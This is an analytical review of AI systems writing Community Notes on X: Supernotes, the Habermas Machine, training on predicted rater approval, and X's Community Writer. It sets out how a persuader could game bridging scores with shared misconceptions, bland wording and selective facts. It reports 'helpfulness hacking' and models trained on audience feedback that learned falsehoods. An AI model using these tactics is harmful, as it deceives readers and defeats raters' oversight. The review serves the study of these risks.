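With two groups and a standard deviation of 1, the misleading claim needs almost 14,000 times as many drafts as the accurate one, compared with about 120 times for a single group. Even when appeal varies a lot, the ratio rises from about 5 with one group to about 21 with two. The accurate claim also becomes harder to publish, which fits what has happened on Community Notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election were never shown to users.

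This argument is strong when applied to crude partisan falsehoods. It is weaker for Community Notes than the table suggests, because its formula doesn't require a fixed level of approval from each side. The argument also assumes that readers on the other side can recognize low quality, and that what appeals to one side doesn't also appeal to the other. A persuader would try to keep both conditions from holding.

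### What can still get through

If both sides shared a misconception, raters would treat the misleading claim as if its quality were +1 and an accurate correction as if its quality were −1. The numbers in the table would swap, so the honest writer would need hundreds of thousands of drafts.

A persuader can use only misconceptions that serve its goal, which limits the danger in party politics. Commercial persuaders can use more of them. For example, a company that sells "detox" drinks might benefit from a note that repeats the popular idea that they flush toxins from the body. Its customers and critics needn't fall on opposite sides of the axis that Community Notes uses.

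A persuader can also exploit claims that few people can check. If raters can't judge quality at all, it doesn't affect the score, and every claim needs an appeal of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, the persuader then needs about 44 drafts to win approval from a single audience and about 1,900 to win it from two opposed audiences, whether the claim is misleading or accurate. Requiring approval from opposed audiences still makes publication harder, but it no longer favors accurate claims. Mohammadi and colleagues report that many contributors lack the specialist knowledge that complex posts require, and that those who have it may never see the posts where it would help.

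Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied how raters respond to difficult claims. They collected 2,250 vaccine-related posts for which contributors had proposed notes, and asked 382 survey participants how believable each post was and how hard it would be to fact-check. Of the posts that seemed easiest to check, 10.5% received a published note, compared with 4.6% of those that seemed both believable and hard to check.

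Contributors proposed as many notes for difficult posts as for easy ones, but the notes on difficult posts received fewer ratings, with a gap of nearly 25 ratings between the easiest and hardest posts. Raters were no more likely to mark notes on difficult posts as incorrect. Wack and colleagues infer that raters avoided the effort of checking. Their measure of difficulty was rough because only two people, neither of them a Community Notes rater, rated each post's difficulty.

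The study doesn't show that false notes on difficult subjects get published. If raters skip these subjects, misleading notes will struggle to collect the ratings they need, just as accurate ones do, and readers will see fewer of both. A persuader would have to make a difficult subject seem easy, with a short, confident note that appears to settle the question. The health notes with irrelevant or misrepresented sources suggest that this can work, at least when raters already find the conclusion plausible.

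Bland text gets around the second condition, because a neutral tone can appeal to both sides. In the research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, raters found highly emotional notes less helpful on average than neutral ones. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that notes are also rated more helpful when they cite unbiased sources. Both preferences are reasonable. But if the same wording wins over both groups, the upper half of the table applies instead of the lower half. With a standard deviation of 2, the persuader then needs 15 drafts instead of 220.

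A neutral tone and a link to a respectable source correlate with accuracy partly because careful writers tend to supply them. Adding them to a finished draft doesn't make its claim truer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates it with answer length. Longer answers may be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

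Bland text can also avoid making a checkable claim. A note under an accurate post about vaccine safety might say only, "Research on this question is ongoing, and estimates vary." Neither side would find much in it to call false, yet it could make readers doubt a well-supported statement. Accurate but selective notes are similarly hard to catch, since checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the slant. Raters on X can mark an empty note as missing key points or as unnecessary, so the persuader has to say enough to seem useful while giving opponents nothing definite to reject.

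## Methods for writing text that will score well

A persuader benefits from writing hundreds of drafts only if it can tell which ones raters will approve of. Researchers have built systems that make such predictions for benign purposes, such as getting more useful notes published or helping divided groups find common ground. They tested these systems in surveys and experiments, not on live platforms.

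### Supernotes

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, wanted to salvage proposed notes that hadn't won enough support from differing raters to appear. No note had appeared on 91% of the posts with proposed notes. They suspected that many notes were too one-sided, and that useful context was often scattered across several notes. In one example, a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One proposed note said that he lacked the authority, another said that he wouldn't do it, and a third linked to news of a plan to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote said that Biden couldn't cancel the debt unilaterally but that his administration was working on the ban, and it cited a source for each point.

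To produce such a note, the system first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, write 100 drafts for each post. Each draft drew on a different selection or ordering of the existing notes. The system prompted the model to write a note that would maximize consensus among raters of diverse opinions, and included the tags that raters had given the existing notes, such as "Argumentative or biased language".

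A second model then predicted how individual raters would judge each draft. De and colleagues trained this model, a neural network, on 2.1 million public Community Notes ratings. Its inputs were 512 numbers representing the post's text, 512 representing the note's text, and only two describing the rater (leniency and viewpoint position, both taken from the Community Notes algorithm). It estimated the probability that the rater would choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". On ratings made after the training period, it reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

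The system used these predictions to simulate a jury. It drew jurors at random from all Community Notes raters, predicted their ratings of a draft, and calculated the bridging score that those ratings would give it. Each rating was drawn at random according to the juror's estimated probabilities, so if every juror had a 60% chance of calling a draft helpful, about 60% of them would do so. Assigning each juror the most likely rating would have produced unanimous approval in that case. Drawing the ratings at random instead reduced the average error in the predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09, which is still sizable next to a publication threshold of 0.40.

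The system also used a language model to reject drafts that were speculative or not neutral, and simpler tests to reject drafts that were over 280 characters or contained links that were broken or absent from the existing notes. The system rejected 8% of drafts for invalid links, and less than 2% each for argumentative language and unclear language. The remaining draft with the highest predicted score became the Supernote.

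De and colleagues tested the jury on existing notes by checking how often its favorite under a post was also the note with the highest actual score. The two matched in 70% of cases, almost twice the rate expected from guessing. They matched 76% of the time when a post had two notes, 73% when it had three, and 49% when it had more. Choosing among 100 drafts is probably harder still, since drafts by one model tend to differ less than notes by different people. The test therefore doesn't show how often the jury finds the best draft.

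### How much the jury contributed

In the main experiment by De and colleagues, 42 paid American participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes. Each participant judged 12 posts from a pool of 100 without knowing which note was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time and rated Supernotes higher on all five qualities they were asked about, with the largest differences on source quality and important context.

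This comparison favored the Supernotes. De and colleagues excluded posts where a note had already reached Helpful status, and used only posts where the jury had scored the Supernote above both the best existing note and the publication threshold. A Supernote could also combine facts from several notes, so participants may have preferred it for containing more information. The 75.2% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of optimizing for the score.

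A follow-up experiment isolated that effect better. Twenty participants compared Supernotes for 40 of the posts with randomly chosen drafts that the same language model had written from the same prompt. Only the Supernotes had gone through scoring and selection, and participants preferred them 61.5% of the time.

| Supernote compared with | Supernote preferred | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
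| Best existing note | 75.2% | 71–79% |
| Best existing note, when the participant rated both helpful | 68.9% | 61–76% |
| Random AI summary | 61.5% | 57–66% |
| Random AI summary of different notes | 62.4% | 57–68% |
| Random AI summary of the same notes | 59.1% | 50–68% |

The last row comes closest to measuring the value of better wording, because both texts were based on the same material. The lower end of its interval is 50%, so the experiment doesn't show whether wording alone made much difference. The 61.5% result is more certain, but it also includes the benefit of choosing which existing notes to use.

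Some of the 61.5% may come from the filters, but they rejected so few drafts that the jury's choice probably accounts for most of it. The figure also omits part of the effect of optimizing for approval, because even a random draft was already somewhat optimized. The prompt asked for consensus, and De and colleagues had chosen that prompt partly because its drafts scored well with the jury.

Participants' preferences also differ from a bridging score. When De and colleagues ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes 0.24. The Supernotes' average was below the publication threshold, even though the jury had predicted more than 0.40 for each one. One possible reason is that each Supernote received only about five ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Another is that picking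 the highest of 100 predictions favors drafts that the jury has overrated. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Survey participants, who were paid to rate the notes they were given, may also judge notes differently from volunteers on X. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that such participants may respond partly to what they think a study expects. Hiding which note was the Supernote reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

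De and colleagues didn't independently check whether the Supernotes were accurate. Allowing only links from existing notes kept the model from inventing sources, but it could still misstate what a source said. The researchers suggested checking links against claims as a future improvement. The experiments therefore show that a simulated jury can raise approval, but not how doing so affects accuracy.

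### The Habermas Machine

Generating many drafts and predicting people's reactions also works for political opinions, where there may be no factual error to correct. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements for a divided group to endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

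*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to write candidate statements, for example 32 of them. A second model, the personalized reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or several leading candidates to vote on. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

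The developers trained both models with data from successive rounds of the procedure. They trained the reward model on participants' rankings to predict what people would prefer, and the first model on statements that participants had rated highly. Unlike the off-the-shelf writer in Supernotes, this writer was trained on approval. According to the 2024 paper, the design goal was to maximize the group's approval ratings.

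Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. The preference was modest, with a little over 56% of participants favoring the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). When the developers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. As with Supernotes, predicting people's reactions and selecting accordingly improved on what the writer could do alone. The reward model, though small and dated, also predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose model, because the developers had trained it on people's actual rankings. A persuader would likewise benefit from good data about its audience.

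The simulated election is not a bridging rule, however. Suppose four members of a group want to lower the voting age and one doesn't. A one-sided statement would get a predicted agreement of 7 out of 7 from each of the four and 1 from the opponent. A compromise would get 5 from each of the four and 4 from the opponent. The one-sided statement wins the election four votes to one, and it also has the higher average, 5.8 against 4.8. A rule that counted only the least satisfied member would choose the compromise. An earlier version of the system tried both averaging and rules like this one.

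The Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. It is therefore good evidence that AI can write statements a mixed group will endorse, but weaker evidence that AI can write text that scores well under a rule like that of Community Notes.

Groups were also less divided after using the system. According to the 2024 paper, sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. Since people's opinions can change when they endorse a text, the developers checked whether bias in the statements had unfairly influenced participants' opinions, and found no statistical relationship. But nobody had instructed the system to favor a side, so a deliberately slanted statement might still have had an effect.

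Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design deliberately ignored the factual quality of opinions. So shared misconceptions are as much a weakness here as on Community Notes. They also warn that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The statements in the experiments were informative, but no group had more than five members.

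Other critics question whether endorsement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. These objections don't cast doubt on the system's ability to obtain endorsement, but they do suggest that a group could endorse a statement without the kind of discussion that would make its endorsement meaningful.

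### Turning approval into a training reward

Supernotes selects among an unchanged model's drafts. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed in June 2025 that developers use predicted approval to change the model itself. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from signals in the scientific community.)

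Li and colleagues propose adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the proposed version, the reward model would predict how various types of Community Notes raters would judge a note. The system would combine those predictions into the note's expected bridging score, which would serve as the reward.

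A model trained this way could write a high-scoring note at the first attempt. Training can also lead the model to often use wording that it almost never used before. In a common version of the method, a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If a phrasing adds Δ to the reward and the penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the phrasing by e^(Δ/β).

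Suppose a phrasing appears in one draft in 1,000 and adds 0.1 to the predicted bridging score. The trained model would use it in about 13% of its notes with a β of 0.02, and in about 96% with a β of 0.01. In a system like Supernotes, which picks from 100 drafts by an unchanged model, the phrasing would seldom be among the drafts.

If a phrasing raises the predicted score by 0.1 because it is clearer, using it is an improvement. But the predicted gain might be an error in the reward model, in which case the writer has learned to use phrasing that real raters wouldn't rate any higher. The Supernotes jury was off by 0.09 on average, so an error of 0.1 on a particular phrasing wouldn't be surprising.

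Human ratings can correct such errors. In the proposal, only humans decide which notes appear, and their ratings of the AI's notes can be used to improve the reward model, so it can learn if raters don't like the phrasing. But if raters like the phrasing and it makes notes less accurate, more ratings will only train the writer to use it more reliably.

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model rewarded for helpfulness ratings may become very good at writing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. They think the problem could grow as models get better at research, because a capable model could assemble seemingly solid evidence for nearly any claim. Raters who opened the links might find pages that appeared to support the note.

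They also warn that maximizing the predicted score alone would lead the model to a safe, bland style, which they describe as "optimally inoffensive". AI-written notes would come to sound alike and might crowd out more expressive human ones.

Li and colleagues suggest extra rewards for notes that are stylistically new or explore different framings, to keep the model experimenting. That might prevent uniformity, but an original note can be as misleading as a bland one. Preventing helpfulness hacking would require something that responds to accuracy, such as the automated source checks they suggest building into the writing process, or AI help for raters.

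### What later experiments add

X has since trained a note-writing model on what raters previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues report how often its notes reach Helpful status, but they don't report a separate check of the notes' accuracy. No published experiment appears to have trained a writer to maximize predicted approval from opposing groups and then asked independent experts whether its text became more or less accurate.

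The closest parallel is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained language models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training increased sales, vote share and engagement, but it also introduced falsehoods. Sales pitches began to misdescribe products, and a post about a news article inflated the number of reported deaths. Campaign messages became more inflammatory, with attacks on "the radical progressive left". The falsehoods and inflammatory language were a side effect of rewarding the models for winning over an audience, and appeared without any instruction to deceive.

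El and Zou's models didn't need approval from people who usually disagree. A bridging score would probably have discouraged the attacks on the left, since left-leaning raters would have objected. It might not have discouraged the inflated death toll, because an exaggerated figure doesn't necessarily offend either side. The experiment therefore makes helpfulness hacking more plausible but doesn't show how much of it a bridging reward would produce.

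Developers can reward accuracy separately, though what counts as accuracy varies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a writer of consensus statements to withstand hostile instructions hidden in its input. One part of the reward was for "factual accuracy", but this meant matching the majority's position, which could be mistaken. The other parts rewarded correct formatting and similarity to a reference statement. No part rewarded predicted approval, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when approval and accuracy conflict.

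*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes health notes and improves without retraining. An AI judge reviews each finished note and the research behind it, and the system stores the lessons for later notes. In the evaluation, a note counted as helpful only if its evidence was relevant and correctly represented, so good style couldn't make up for a misused source. An AI judge preferred the system's notes to human-written ones in 89.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence of quality than the figure suggests, because the judge compared notes on the same four qualities that the system had received feedback on, including understandability and trustworthiness, and the system may partly have learned to meet the judge's criteria.

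Human judges also favored a system that doesn't use a simulated jury. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify what information a post and any existing notes left out, search the web for it, and write a new note. Human evaluators, who assessed factuality separately from helpfulness, preferred these notes to human-written notes with Helpful status in 69% of comparisons. This was a harder test than the one Supernotes faced, because the competing notes had already won approval on X. Singh and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to better coverage of context. An AI writer can therefore outdo approved human notes just by finding more of the relevant information, so a gain in approval isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation.

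### Writers without a hidden goal

These experiments show that AI systems can predict a mixed audience's approval well enough to improve what they write. Selection had a modest measured benefit in Supernotes, but that system used a small model from 2024 and described each rater with only two numbers. Stronger writers and better predictions would probably increase the benefit.

None of the experiments gave the writer an opinion to promote in secret. Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024) quotes Michael Henry Tessler, one of the system's developers, as saying that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". The Supernotes prompt included an instruction not to add facts. But the Supernotes system selected which existing facts to include, and a persuader could use that selection to introduce a slant without writing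 anything false.

Suppose that one draft in ten favors the persuader's side, and that favoring a side has no effect on approval. A persuader who writes 100 drafts would then have about ten to choose from. The best of ten scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. Writing 1,000 drafts would give the persuader about 100 favorable ones and make up the difference, so the hidden goal would require only some extra computing.

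A slanted note would lose more of its score if raters noticed the slant and marked the note down, as the designers of bridging systems hope. Researchers could measure this loss by giving one writer a hidden goal and another writer none, having the same simulated jury select from each writer's drafts, and comparing how human raters score the selected notes. They would also need experts to check the accuracy of both sets of notes, and surveys to find out whether readers' opinions moved toward the goal.

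## What happened when AI systems wrote notes on X

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on September 2, 2025. A year later, AI systems were writing more than half of the notes that reached Helpful status. Volunteers rate these notes under real posts, so X is the best available test of whether AI can write notes that earn high bridging scores outside a survey. Researchers have measured the notes' approval, speed and volume far more closely than their accuracy.

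### How X admits and rewards AI writers

To run an AI writer, a developer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program, describe three checks on a new writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

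None of these checks tests whether a note is true, and they reject few writers. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by June 2026, only 5 failed on ClaimOpinion. Another 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and the rest either never finished the trial or never used their access. Developers can run drafts through ClaimOpinion before submitting them, so X gives every AI writer a simple predictor of approval.

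Raters see purple text marking AI-generated notes. AI writers cannot rate notes, as Analytics India Magazine reported when X announced the program, so human raters still decide which notes appear.

The number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes that reached Helpful status, minus the number that raters rejected, divided by all its recent notes. The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so choosing posts that few people see doesn't lower a writer's hit rate. The last column of the table shows how many Helpful notes, net of rejections, a writer would gain each day if it used its full quota and every note counted.

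| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Net Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies a writer's published output by 20. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach Helpful status and 9.0% are rejected, a hit rate of about 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day. Successful writers also get larger feeds of candidate posts, and the best can see live rating counts, listed separately for raters on each side and in the middle.

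The quota protects volunteers' time, and an honest developer can raise their hit rate by writing clearer, better-sourced notes. But a false note that raters like increases the quota as much as an accurate one does, and an accurate note that splits raters lowers the hit rate. A developer who wants to write many notes therefore has a reason to avoid the most divisive posts, even when those posts badly need correcting.

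### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker of MIT ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, one language model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Li and Bakker designed the system with broad approval in mind, instructing the first model to look for sources from across the political spectrum and requiring drafts to pass ClaimOpinion. The system had no simulated jury like the one in Supernotes.

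The writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

Overall, 13.07% of the AI's notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker argue that timing distorts this comparison. X showed the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, while humans could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51.

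That difference matters because the scoring formula favors notes with more ratings. If a note's ratings average 0.50 above what the raters' leniency and viewpoints predict, it would score about 0.36 with 22 ratings, which is below the threshold of 0.40, and about 0.43 with 51, which is above it.

Li and Bakker analyzed individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1. Among centrist raters, human notes averaged about 0.79, and AI notes scored about 0.10 (ten percentage points) higher. The advantage shrank toward both political extremes, but faster on the right. In a version of the analysis with three groups of raters, AI notes led by 9.8 points among centrists, 9.5 among left-leaning raters and 1.2 among right-leaning raters.

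The ten-point figure for centrists therefore overstates how much the AI gained in bridging score. For raters at −0.5 and +0.5, the positions used in the earlier worked example, the fitted model gives leads of about 10 points and 1 point respectively. The average is about 6 points, which would raise a note's bridging score by roughly 0.06. That could lift a borderline note over the threshold but would be too small to lift a weak one over it.

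Differences in sources may help explain the uneven result. Human writers cited posts on X far more often than the AI writer, which cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes about four to six times as often as they did. Right-leaning raters may trust those three sources less, though Li and Bakker didn't test this explanation.

As a second way around the timing problem, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, and recalculated the bridging scores. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. The publication threshold was crossed by 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates were low because each note now had only about eight ratings.

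Raters who judged an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. The AI's advantage is real but small, and much weaker than survey participants' preference for Supernotes. This contrast is a reason not to assume that survey results will carry over to a live platform, though it doesn't show that surveys exaggerate, because the two systems differ.

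### Comparing all AI notes with all human notes

The R Street Institute, a US think tank, found a much larger advantage when it compared all AI notes with all human notes from September 2025 through March 2026. The 24 active AI writers produced 31,464 notes, of which 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The gap was wider for political notes, at 15.8% against 5.7%.

Much of this gap may come from which posts get notes. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have flagged, whereas humans can write under any post, including those that hardly anyone sees. In Li and Bakker's study, which compared notes on the same posts, human notes reached Helpful status 18.02% of the time, about twice the human average in the R Street data and almost the same as the AI rate. The periods and samples differ, but the match suggests that an average human writer working from the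 same posts as the AI writers might have done about as well.

The R Street study also introduces a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated Helpful among those that raters either approved or rejected. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This is another measure of approval, though the study treats it as a measure of quality. It excludes the more than 70% of AI notes and more than 70% of human notes that never reached a verdict.

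Raters rated AI notes "not helpful" 31.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% for human notes. Combining these shares with the tags raters chose to explain their ratings gives the approximate share of all ratings that included each complaint.

| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative or biased | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Opinion or speculation | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Incorrect | 10.1% | 11.2% |
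| Note not needed | 16.1% | 15.0% |

Raters called AI notes biased about 40% less often than human notes, but incorrect only about 10% less often. Li and Bakker found a similar pattern on matched posts. Among critical ratings, complaints about bias and sourcing were less common for AI notes than for human notes, while complaints of error were about as common. In raters' judgment, AI notes were better mainly in tone and sourcing rather than accuracy.

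AI writers were worst at judging when a post didn't need a note. One rejected AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was only a joke. Li and Bakker's AI writer made the same kind of mistake, taking satire and personal opinions literally. Accurate but unnecessary notes waste raters' time, though raters seem able to recognize them.

### X's own AI writer

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues describe the system and report its results for June 2 to 29, 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and three also helped develop the scoring algorithm. X has released the writer's code, and the writer's notes and their ratings are public, so outsiders can check the counts.

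The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, using features such as a post's text, its engagement and its author's history with Community Notes. It then gives the promising posts to two versions of Grok, X's language model. One is a general model with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, is the model that X trained on what raters had found helpful. Both can search the web and X, and can skip a post if it needs no correction or the evidence is too weak.

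Each version writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version. Several filters then decide whether to submit a note. A customized Grok model predicts whether raters will approve of the draft. Another filter compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. For posts with images or video, a third filter checks whether screenshots of the cited pages match the post. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

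Predicted or past approval thus shapes the choice of posts and drafts, the training of CN Grok, and decisions to submit or delete notes. This makes the Community Writer the closest thing in public use to a system that writes for a bridging score. The screenshot filter checks evidence directly, but it covers only posts with media, and X uses it to remove notes that are unlikely to win approval.

In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else's to reach that status. Its notes received 22% of all ratings, partly because some were deleted early and stopped collecting them. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up, it was first 60% of the time. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes.

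The Community Writer is selective mostly in which posts it chooses and which notes it discards. Across its feeds it drafted about 240,000 notes in June, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 published. But for any one post, each model had at most three drafts to choose from. Under the selection model described earlier, the best of three independent drafts is only about 0.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. A persuader determined to make a particular claim under a particular post would have to search through many more drafts, and the Community Writer's results don't show how well that would work. The results also cover the system as a whole, so the contribution of CN Grok's training is unknown.

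AI writing has added to the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no note proposed by a human. They infer that human contributors saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer. Either way, raters had no human-written note to compare with the AI's.

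### Concentration in a few systems

AI writers took over much of the program within months. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight accounts using the official AI interface. By then, the most prolific contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). In May 2026, the news site Indicator, which tracks AI-written notes, found that eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes. *Briefing* (2026), by Renée DiResta and two Indicator journalists, reports that X ran most of the AI writing by September.

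| Period | AI writers counted | Share of published notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | 8 accounts | 5–10% a day | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| May 2026, first three weeks | 8 accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 6 Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

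The six accounts also wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. DiResta and the Indicator journalists write that X's paper, its code and a thread by one of its engineers first revealed that X was behind most of these notes. Before that, Indicator had described the AI contributors as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, and the R Street Institute had attributed the most productive AI writers to small operators, often individuals. Raters can see from the purple label that an AI wrote a note, but outside observers evidently could not tell from the label or the notes who was running the AI.

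Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and faces the same quotas. DiResta and the journalists point to advantages that equal rules don't remove. X can run its own models and draft notes on a scale that would be expensive for an unpaid outsider, and it can search its own posts, which notes often cite, without paying for access. X also prohibits using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model, so an outside developer probably couldn't build an equivalent of CN Grok. They estimate that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes reach Helpful status once deleted notes are counted, a rate similar to other leading bots and below some prolific humans, which suggests that it dominates largely because it writes so many notes.

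This makes it harder for an outside persuader to gain influence on X, because a fast and well-funded competitor reaches most posts first. But a slant in one system could also affect half of what readers see. The R Street Institute warned that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent bias, and that the bridging requirement only partly protects against it. Each note could satisfy both sides even if the choice of posts favored one. Miller and colleagues compare topics but don't report whether the Community Writer corrects one party's posts more often than the other's.

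Concentration could also make notes more alike, as Li and colleagues warned when they proposed training on community feedback. The published evaluations don't track the similarity of notes over time, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the R Street data, the ten most-cited websites account for about 31% of AI citations and 4% of human ones. But on the posts Li and Bakker studied, human writers relied on X itself more heavily than the AI writer relied on any single site. Comparing the wording and arguments of notes published before and after September 2025 would test this more directly.

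### Election claims that go without notes

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumors, which she has studied for several election cycles (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026). The bot looks for requests for notes about US elections, gathers evidence and drafts corrections, with several models checking one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

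Finding evidence was harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block bots, and so do social platforms where election officials often post explanations. Her bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already said. Evidence about new rumors is even harder to find, because somebody has to find out what happened before an AI can look it up. A persuader with a ready-made story can post without waiting for evidence.

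The other obstacle is getting raters to agree. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's vote count as it was being updated and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both human and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached Helpful status. DiResta supports the consensus requirement because it gives notes legitimacy with people who distrust official sources, but she concludes that an accurate, neutral correction may never appear when the subject is intensely partisan.

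NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, found the same problem on a larger scale. It collected posts on X that made false claims about the midterms and reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 of the posts had notes. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not hold for election falsehoods in general. It also doesn't measure whether published notes were accurate.

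The growth in AI notes has not closed this gap. The R Street Institute found that AI writers did better than humans on political notes, but more than four in five of the AI-written ones still went unpublished.

### What is known about accuracy

The expert review that found 97.5% of vaccine notes accurate covered notes written before X allowed AI writers. Li and Bakker, the R Street Institute, and Miller and colleagues all judge AI notes by how raters responded, and none reports having experts check a sample of published AI notes. The "incorrect" tag can't replace an expert check, because a rater who is fooled by a note won't use it.

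CJR analyzed AI-written notes and found many that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, including one from 2025 stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. In the examples CJR describes, raters kept the notes from being published. This is encouraging, but almost any American reader would notice these errors. A subtler error, or one that both sides already believed, would test the raters better.

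In October 2025, an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely stating that a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was new. The draft was visible only to some users and never reached Helpful status, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected its note. Raters control which notes appear under a post, but they can't stop people from sharing a rejected or unrated draft that looks official.

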